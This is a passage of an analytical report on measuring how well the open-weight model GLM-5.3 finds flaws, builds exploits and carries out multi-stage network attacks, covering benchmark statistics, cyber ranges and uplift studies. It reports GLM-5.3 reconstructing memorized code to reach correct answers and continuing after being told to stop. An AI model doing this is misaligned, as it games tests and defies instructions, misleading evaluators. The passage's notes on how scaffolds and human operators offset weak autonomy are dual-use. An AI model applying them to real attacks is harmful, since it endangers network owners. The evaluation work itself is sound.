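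The lower end of the interval matters most for judging danger, because the possibility that GLM-5.3 might be three points better than the frontier offers no reassurance. The lower end suggests that the model is at most about 1.5 points worse at this task, which is a strong result for Z.ai if the test conditions were fair.

Small tests support much weaker claims. The security company Cantina's model apex-flash-1 solved 40 of 60 held-out tasks (tasks kept out of its training), or 66.7%, and Claude Opus 5 solved 43, or 71.7%. The 95% interval for the difference is plus or minus 16.5 points, so apex-flash-1 could be 21 points worse than Opus 5 or 11 points better. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus five points would take about 650 tasks.

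Even an interval of plus or minus 16.5 points is too narrow if the tasks are related. A model is likely to solve or fail several tasks from the same program together, depending on whether it understands how that program reads files. Suppose the 60 tasks came in groups of five from the same program, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in a group. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the interval would widen to about plus or minus 24 points. CyberGym has the same weakness, with an average of eight tasks per project. A correlation of 0.3 there would multiply the variance by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.1, and the data would then support parity only within about five points. Evaluators can account for this by calculating the error from whole projects instead of single tasks.

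### When the evaluator finds the right code first

A cheap model can look as good as an expensive one if somebody else does the hard part of the search. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave examples of flaws the model had found by itself. One, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, let an outsider take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, cut out the faulty function and showed it to eight inexpensive models, most of them small. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports that all eight flagged the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

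Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the advantage lies in the software and expertise that direct the search. AISLE has an interest in that conclusion because it builds such systems. The result still matters for parity claims, because a task on which eight very different models all score 100% can't show that any one of them matches the frontier.

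AISLE also gave the models a lot of help by showing them the right function from a very large codebase and telling them that part of the data came from the network. Fort acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also acknowledges that none of them had tools or could run code. The FreeBSD flaw was also fairly easy to spot for a model already looking at the right code. On a subtler flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one of the eight models recovered the full chain of reasoning in a single answer, and another said the code was robust.

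The most damaging criticism came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave one of the models the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and repeated it with more models, running six of them three times each on the fixed function. Of those 18 answers, 12 were false alarms. A seventh model, run once, also gave a false alarm. All of these models had caught the original flaw every time, but a program that printed "vulnerable" for any input would have caught it too.

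Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, judged the fixed code correctly in all three attempts. This is promising but weak evidence, because the true error rate could still be as high as 63% after three independent trials without an error, and these trials all used the same function.

False alarms matter because flaws are rare. Suppose a model scans 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a real flaw, and it catches all 10. If it also wrongly flags two thirds of the 9,990 sound functions, it produces 6,660 false alarms, and one alarm in 667 is real. At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours to check them all, or most of a working year. The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate.

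| Sound functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real flaws found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 6,660 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 999 | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The false-alarm rate for ordinary code is probably lower than two-thirds. That figure comes from a single function that looks almost exactly like a flawed one, and Fort suspects that the prompts nudged the models towards reporting a flaw. But even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten out of eleven alarms would be wrong.

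How much this protects anyone depends on how easily false alarms can be weeded out. If a suspected flaw would crash the program, the model can write an input to trigger it, run the program and drop the alarm if there is no crash. GLM-5.3's CyberGym score is direct evidence that it can write such inputs, an ability the AISLE test did not examine. False alarms are a bigger obstacle for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets users see records they shouldn't, because checking those takes more judgement.

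False alarms also affect attackers and defenders differently. An attacker can ignore any report that looks doubtful and needs only one real flaw. A maintainer has to read every plausible report, and Fort says that a flood of bad ones ended the curl project's programme of paying people to find flaws. A model that raises many false alarms can therefore be a nuisance to maintainers but still somewhat useful to an attacker who can check its suggestions automatically.

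### Answers from memory

GLM-5.3 may owe part of its success on discovery tests to code it has seen before. Irregular, the firm that ran the multi-stage attack scenarios, also planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. A review of the transcripts, aided by an AI agent, found that code reconstructed from memory had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

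The likely explanation is that the model has memorized the original file and can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the original is stored in the model's parameters.

The model didn't necessarily need its memory for all of that 80% of successes. In some runs, the remembered code gave it an early clue, while in others the code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Measuring how many flaws it would have missed without its memory would take another experiment, with the same kinds of flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may inflate every model's scores without changing their ranking much. The inflation may not be equal, though, because developers train on different code.

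In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Evaluators who score only the answers would miss this, and an instruction is not enough to prevent it.

A test with planted flaws can exaggerate a model's ability to find new ones, because the model may remember the original code and notice the change. Memory helps much less with zero-days. When a flaw has been in a program for 20 years, every copy in the training data contains it too, so the model has no clean version to compare it with. Knowing the project well or remembering a similar mistake elsewhere could still help, but that counts as real skill because it would help an attacker just as much.

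The vulnerabilities in CyberGym are old and their fixes are public, so a model may have read the corrected code, a discussion of the flaw or even an input that triggers it. CyberGym also draws on the same OSS-Fuzz records that some developers use for training. If Z.ai's training data overlapped with CyberGym's tasks, its model's score would partly measure recall. The overlap could be accidental, because a developer that trains on tens of thousands of public cases may include some test tasks.

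### Independent tests of exploit-building

Outside evaluations of GLM-5.3 have mostly tested how well it builds exploits. They can't confirm that it matches the frontier at finding flaws, because they tell the model what the flaw is, but they do provide an independent check on Z.ai's figures.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on October 30. It first measured GLM-5.3 at 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). According to the logs, the score was low because in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 never called the tool that runs and scores its code, so it earned nothing for whatever it had written. The institute then changed three settings that control how the model's reasoning is switched on and passed back to it between turns. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.2's rose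 to 3.37.

An evaluator who had stopped after the first run would have reported a model with almost no ability to build exploits. Changing the settings raised the score by 48 percentage points, far more than the sampling error discussed above. The institute couldn't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

CAISI published its own assessment on September 17. According to Fasano and colleagues, it described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI scored the model at about 9.8 on ExploitBench, but it counted the best of three tries at each task, which raises the score. The table converts the various results into percentages of the maximum.

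| ExploitBench test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% and 24% in separate reports | about 61%, best of three tries |

Apart from the failed first run, the results agree fairly well. Z.ai does not seem to have exaggerated its ExploitBench score, which makes its CyberGym score more believable, although nobody in this group repeated that test.

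The averages do not show an important difference at the top of the scale. With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the last marker, full code execution, in 7 of the 41 tasks. In one more task, it gained control over what the program would do next. GLM-5.2 reached neither level in any task. The most cyber-capable models in the July comparison by UK AISI / CAISI achieved full code execution in 20 of 41 tasks on average. On its page about exploit tests, Anthropic reports 21 of 41 for Mythos Preview, counting both unaided runs and runs with occasional hints.

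GLM-5.3's average score is close to Mythos Preview's, but Mythos Preview completed 20 of 41 exploits, about three times as many as GLM-5.3's 7. The exact ratio is uncertain because the evaluators used different settings and numbers of attempts, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone. The averages make GLM-5.3 look closer to the April frontier than it is because they give too much credit for unfinished exploits.

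Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, is a more extreme example. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but didn't achieve full code execution in any of the 41 tasks. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which could matter to an attacker with time for hundreds of attempts.

Fasano and colleagues also rate GLM-5.3 as strong at building exploits, and they compare it with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger of a free competitor, and that comparison makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than a comparison with Mythos 5 would. But the finding that GLM-5.3 builds working exploits doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, because the Japanese institute ran the code GLM-5.3 submitted and confirmed from its behaviour that the exploits worked.

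The institute acknowledged limits to its test. It ran V8 by itself, without the other defences that an exploit would have to get through in a real browser. The flaws were public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses, fixes or working exploits in training. The scoring shows that the submitted code achieved a given effect, but not which weakness it used. But the institute also warned against treating a poor result as proof that an ability is absent, because attackers can change the tools, the prompts and the model itself.

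Memorization probably doesn't explain every result on ExploitBench. Anthropic says Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, so it can't have copied that reliability from them. But this is a single example from a different model, and nobody has published a comparable analysis for GLM-5.3.

### A checklist for claims of parity

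On the public evidence, GLM-5.3 is level with the frontier of August 2026, within about three to five points, at triggering flaws already described to it. It can also find real flaws in real software. Whether it finds new ones as often as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is unknown, because no published test has compared the models on that task. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considers the model better at discovery than at deeper exploitation, but this doesn't show how it compares with its rivals at either.

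A test that could answer the question would fix its margin of parity in advance, include enough tasks to support that margin, and meet five conditions:

1. The models search for flaws they cannot have seen. The best candidates came to light after training ended, or sit in private code. If evaluators have to plant flaws in public code, they should read the transcripts for remembered passages, since forbidding the model to use them does not work.
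2. Fixed copies of the same code appear among the tasks, unlabelled, along with ordinary sound code. Evaluators report the false-alarm rate next to the detection rate.
3. Each model starts with the whole codebase and no hint about where the flaw is or what kind it is. If a scaffold narrows the search first, all the models use the same one.
4. The budgets are equal, and the evaluators state in what unit. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Claude Opus 4.8 to reach the first level of progress, an average of 11.3 million, but cost about half as much ($3.70 against $7.26). Equal tokens would favour Opus 4.8 and equal money would favour GLM-5.3. Money is usually the better unit for judging what an attacker could do.
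5. Only confirmed findings count. A person or an automatic check has to reproduce each flaw, merge duplicates and establish that it was new, and the evaluators record how many hours of expert time this took for each model.

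## Measuring how far the model can carry an attack alone

GLM-5.3 can find flaws and sometimes turn one into a working exploit without help, which at best gets an attacker into a single machine. Getting through the rest of the network unaided takes long-horizon autonomy. CyberGym and ExploitBench don't measure that because each of their tasks involves only one flaw. Evaluators instead use capture-the-flag tasks, which test many security skills one at a time, and cyber ranges, which require a model to combine those skills over hours of work.

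### What capture-the-flag tasks leave out

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a deliberate weakness in a small target, such as a website or a program, to find a hidden string. AISI has a private suite of 96 such tasks, which it calls narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would suit someone with ten or more years in the field. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

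These puzzles leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. The player knows that a weakness exists, and finding the string confirms success. The player rarely has to remember something learned hours earlier or choose well between several routes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they caused.

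Older suites have also become so easy that they no longer separate the leading models. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used public benchmark. AISI's suite is close to this point. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing.

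A nearly saturated test can hide a large difference between models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network-attack tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 100%. On multi-stage scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, more than twice as high.

### A simulated company network

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure how well models carry out long attacks on their own. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so even an unfinished run shows how far the model got.

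Few researchers outside institutes and specialist companies can run this kind of test or repeat AISI's range results. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that open, reproducible simulations of networks with many machines are scarce, and that public benchmarks mostly test isolated skills.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. When Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

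That starting point matters for a model like GLM-5.3, because the range leaves out the stage where its skill at finding flaws would help most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats breaking in as a set of alternative routes, only one of which has to work. If tricking an employee succeeds with probability *a* and exploiting a vulnerability succeeds with probability *b*, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose *a* is 30% and a better supply of vulnerabilities raises *b* from 10% to 50%. The chance of getting in rises from 37% to 65%, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises by the same factor, about 1.8, however weak the model is at the later stages. A poor range score is therefore weak evidence of how much GLM-5.3 could improve an attacker's chances of entry.

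### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and on the range

AISI's study of July 2026, done before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, is the best public comparison of an open-weight model's results on short tasks and on ranges. It put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on ranges. For the short tasks, AISI used 70 of its narrow tasks that allow comparison with older models, and gave each model five attempts per task with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. On a range called The Last Ones, AISI generally gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

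GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. In AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. This suggests that GLM-5.2 met a particular obstacle after step 11, since a model that was generally bad at long tasks would probably have fallen behind sooner. AISI is more cautious, noting that a stall could mean either that the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or that it couldn't sustain its planning, and that the record of completed steps doesn't show which.

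The difference between four months and seven is also imprecise. Each lag is measured from the release date of the earlier model that did about as well, so it can only change in jumps. If GLM-5.2 had completed a few more steps on the range, its nearest match there would have been Opus 4.6, and its lag would have been four months. But AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, and a second open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, showed the same pattern more strongly. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

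The table gives several models' results on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5's two completions come from AISI's first test of the model, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The three completions come from AISI's May update.

| Model | Release | Full completions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | None | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
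| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | | 6 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | None reported | Stalled after about step 11 |

Two versions of Mythos Preview appear because Anthropic gave AISI a newer one after the first test, so a result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July the best closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had come close to completing the range.

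### How small differences multiply

Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given success at all earlier stages. If a model has probability *p* of getting through each of 32 steps and cannot retry, it completes the range with probability *p*³². The last column of the table shows what happens if the model notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success.

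| Success per step | Completes 32 steps, no retries | Completes 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

Without retries, a model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes the range about 15 times as often as one that succeeds at 90%. The gap comes entirely from a difference in skill at each step, but an evaluator who saw only the completion rates might conclude that the weaker model lacks autonomy.

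Compounding alone can't explain GLM-5.2's longer lag on the range, because Opus 4.6 faced the same 32 steps, and two models that were equally reliable at every step would get equally far. But the narrow tasks are not precise enough to show that the two models are equally reliable. In the simple model without retries, an average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95% success per step, and an average of 11 corresponds to about 92%. The standard error of a score on 70 tasks can be as much as six points, so a three-point difference could easily go undetected on the narrow tasks but still reduce a model's average progress on the range by five steps.

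The retry column shows how much recovering from errors helps. One retry helps the 90% model more than raising its success rate to 98% would. The calculation assumes that the failure was due to chance and that the model detects it. A model that can't do a step will fail the second time too, and one that doesn't detect its failure won't try again.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. If all 32 were equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply that it completes about 22% of runs, but it completed none. Mythos Preview's first average of 22 steps would imply about 46%, but it completed three of ten. Both results are lower than the formula predicts, which could be because a few hard steps stop many of the runs, though with so few runs either shortfall could be chance. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own model ignores correlation between stages and treat range results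 as a proxy for an attacker's real chances of success.

### How much ten runs can show

Zero completions in ten runs are compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 31%. At that rate, a model would fail ten times in a row about 2.4% of the time, which is roughly the usual cutoff for a 95% confidence interval. The evidence on Opus 4.5 was even weaker in April, when AISI had given it only five runs with the full budget. Zero completions in five runs are compatible with a rate of up to 52%.

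A much lower success rate could still matter to an attacker. A model that completes 5% of its runs has a 60% chance of failing all ten in a test like AISI's. AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so at a 5% success rate an attacker would pay about $920 for each completed attack. A criminal group could afford that, though a real victim might notice the failed attempts. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 5%, an evaluator would need 72 runs without a success. Those runs would cost about $3,300, which an evaluator could also afford.

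Success counts are equally imprecise. Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and GPT-5.5's two in ten with 3% to 56%. If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored higher on AISI's expert-level tasks, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. The two models may well be about equally capable. The gap between Mythos Preview's six completions and the older Opus 4.6's none is stronger evidence of a real difference, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time if those two models were equally capable.

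Counting the steps a model completes yields more information from a small number of runs than recording only success or failure. A run that ends at step 30 and one that ends at step 3 are both failures, but only the first suggests that a small improvement would make the model dangerous on its own. Evaluators should publish the result of each run, because an average of 16 steps could describe ten similar runs or a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

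### GLM-5.3 on multi-stage scenarios

The most direct evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from Irregular's 13 scenarios, which draw on real incidents. Each requires the model to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover when an approach fails. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks, and in the three it completed at least once, it worked across several machines and wrote and repaired its own tools to obtain the target data. The model can therefore, at least occasionally, complete a whole attack on a simulated network by itself.

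Counting the scenarios a model completed "at least once" can make it look more reliable than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, but its average success rate was only 27%. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 (23%) at least once, so its average success rate can't be higher than 23%. If its average were lower by the same proportion as GPT-5.6 Sol's, it would be about 10%. This estimate is rough because the two sets of scenarios differed in size and Irregular may have allowed different numbers of attempts.

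GLM-5.3 seems to have improved on GLM-5.2, which Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found strongest on short, bounded tasks. GLM-5.2 solved three such tasks that required exploitation in several steps and a change of approach after an initial failure. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a leading closed model from February 2026, completed no scenario from start to finish. GLM-5.3 completed at least one on this test in August, but it was still well short of GPT-5.6 Sol.

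### The frontier in December 2026

Frontier models have since advanced much further. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way through. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

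GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No run | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the tested conditions. Those conditions favoured the models, since the range had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models still behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones were inadequate. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive,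 Henry de Zoete, as saying that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

Matching GPT-5.6 Sol at triggering known flaws doesn't make a model capable of taking over a hardened network, because GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do that either. GLM-5.3 also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's scenarios, so it would probably fail on Zero Energy too.

Even the Astra results don't show what happens when someone is defending the network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, since the same model got through AISI's hardened network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations need to move beyond puzzles and passive targets to environments with active defenders.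 Weak autonomy might matter more against active defenders, because a model that makes many mistakes gives them more chances to notice it.

### How the token budget changes the result

A model can also fail a long test because the evaluator stopped it too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, including by Mythos Preview.

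An AI agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. In AISI's analysis of security and software tasks, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures can be mistaken for a lack of autonomy.

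AISI measured this effect using time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the same frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14.

More tokens bring diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so most of the expense of a thorough evaluation comes from repeating many tasks many times.

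Some models gain nothing from a larger token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models on The Last Ones range with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the limit, so their scores understate what they could do with more. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability early in the range. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, apparently because it was already completing most of the range.

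The token budget probably doesn't explain GLM-5.2's result on short tasks. AISI repeated that comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models. It is less clear whether a larger budget would get it past the point where it stalled on the range.

One way to choose a budget is by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 2% of runs succeed when stopped at $5, 20% when stopped at $20, and 25% when stopped at $80. The cost per success is then at most $250, $100 and $320 respectively. An attacker who wants the cheapest successful attack would stop at about $20 and start again, whereas an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do should keep going to $80. AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success fell and then rose on difficult tasks. On a real network, starting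 again is less attractive because the failed attempt may have alerted the victim.

### Finding out why a run stalled

The final score can mislead evaluators about why a model failed. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

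Evaluators should first check that the test set-up works. The Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench was close to zero because of settings unrelated to the model's security skill. A similar fault would distort the results even more in a range, where one failure can block all later steps.

If the set-up works, the evaluator can give the model whatever it failed to obtain, such as access to the next machine, and let the run continue. If the model then completes another ten steps, it probably lacked a single skill, which a person or another model might be able to supply. If it soon stalls again, it has a broader weakness. RAND observed one AI model using another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker could use this kind of help deliberately.

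The evaluator can also give the difficult step to a fresh copy of the model as a separate task, with all the information it needs. If the copy succeeds, the original probably had the skill but lost track of something during the long run. If the copy fails repeatedly, losing track is unlikely to be the main problem.

A model that can't complete an attack alone may be able to with different tools. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits* describes an experiment with six older models on ten simulated networks, most of them with 25 to 50 machines. Without help, no model completed an attack on any of the networks. With Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's general instructions into detailed commands, models succeeded on nine of the ten. Because the models were the same, much of their apparent inability to carry out a long attack came from trouble with the detailed commands. However, the researchers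 had built some of the tools with these networks in mind, so Incalmo may also have supplied some of the missing skill.

Extending the budget shows whether the model stopped only because it ran out of tokens. A lack of further progress is harder to interpret because the scaffold can also cause it. In their main experiments, whenever the model's working text exceeded 130,000 tokens, McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier part of the run with a summary the model wrote. A run of 100 million tokens can involve hundreds of these summaries, and if one omits an important password, the model may appear to have lost its persistence. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains from a larger budget may reflect the test procedure rather than a limit of the model.

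| Change to the test | If the model now succeeds or gets much further | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the result of the step where it stalled | It probably lacked one skill | It has trouble with planning or with several skills |
| Give that step alone to a fresh copy | It has the skill but lost track during the long run | It probably lacks the skill |
| Provide better tools | It had trouble carrying out its plans | The plans themselves, or the knowledge behind them, may be inadequate |
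| Raise the token limit | The evaluator had stopped it too soon | More spending is unlikely to help with this scaffold |

The danger GLM-5.2 poses depends partly on why it stalled after step 11. If it lacked one skill, an attacker with that skill could help it past the obstacle in a few minutes and leave it to continue. If it had lost track of its work, someone would have to supervise it for the rest of the attack. Its quick progress up to step 11 makes a single obstacle more likely, but AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open-weight models. Only restarting the model beyond the step where it stalled would show how much further it could go.

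## Testing how far people, software and other models make up for weak autonomy

GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated company network, and GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, but both models were working alone. A real attacker could bring in a skilled person at the difficult points, build a scaffold to divide and check the work, or have another model do the planning. In testing for *The Offensive Frontier*, a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, which sells security services to the US government, only one of 18 models could carry out a full attack. Booz Allen doesn't find this reassuring, because a model that handles even part of an intrusion saves an attacker time and expertise.

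| Substitute | What it supplies | What it costs | Who can afford it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Choice of target, judgement, a way out of dead ends | Skilled working time, which limits the number of attacks | Groups that already have operators; a novice would have to hire or learn | A randomized uplift study, or a range run with every intervention recorded |
| Scaffold | Division of work, tools, stored results, automatic checks | Engineering time for the first builder, little for anyone who copies it | Almost anyone for public software; well-funded teams for a large custom system | The same model and tasks with different scaffolds |
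| Planning model | The order of steps, a record of progress, decisions to change course | More computing and, with a closed model, the risk of refusals or a ban | Anyone who can run or rent a second model | Each model alone, then the pair |

### A human operator

A person can make a large difference with very little work. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes finding a new flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, by giving plain requests to OpenAI's 2025 model o3, without a scaffold or tools. But Heelan, an expert, was already auditing that part of the kernel and had decided where to look.

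Newer models need less direction. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to search for flaws in Windows and found the first after 76 minutes. Setting up the tools took about an hour of that, and reading the code took 13 minutes. McIntosh still had to do some of the work. When McIntosh repeated the hunt with open-weight models, a GLM model found a flaw unaided and most of the others needed a nudge. By then McIntosh knew there was a flaw to find, which makes it much easier to tell when to nudge a model and in which direction.

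The number of attacks a group can run at once depends on how much of an operator's time each run takes. If a four-hour run takes ten minutes of that time, one operator could in principle supervise 24 runs at once, but only four if it takes an hour. Evaluators can measure this by having an experienced operator work with the model on a cyber range and recording how long each intervention takes and what skill it requires. A count of assisted completions would not distinguish a run that needed one five-minute correction from one that an expert steered throughout.

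### How to design an uplift study

A controlled uplift study measures how much a model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it. The comparison is needed because an expert who succeeds with the model might have done just as well without it. The study's designers have to choose the participants, the comparison group, the task and the outcome to measure.

The participants should resemble the actor in the threat model. For a ransomware group that can move through networks but has never found a zero-day, suitable participants would be penetration testers (people companies pay to attack their systems) with no experience in vulnerability research. A study of university students would provide little evidence about that group.

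*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition is necessary because people can lower a model's performance. In tests of biology questions and coding, language models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. A study of GLM-5.3 should also let the group without it use older AI models, because attackers already have those.

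Researchers can't ethically ask participants to commit a crime, such as breaking into a real company, so they have to use a substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation. That is a modest standard, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

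One proposed measure of the outcome is an uplift ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. If 5% of people succeed alone and 25% succeed with the model, the ratio is 5. If nobody succeeds alone, the ratio is treated as infinite and is taken as a sign that the model has given people a new ability.

The ratio is a poor measure for skilled people when the outcome is the share who succeed. If half of them succeed alone, it can't exceed 2. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect, but a group can't reach that if more than 20% of its members succeed alone. Experienced attackers probably have the most to gain from GLM-5.3, and for them it would be better to measure the time taken or the number of usable flaws found in a week.

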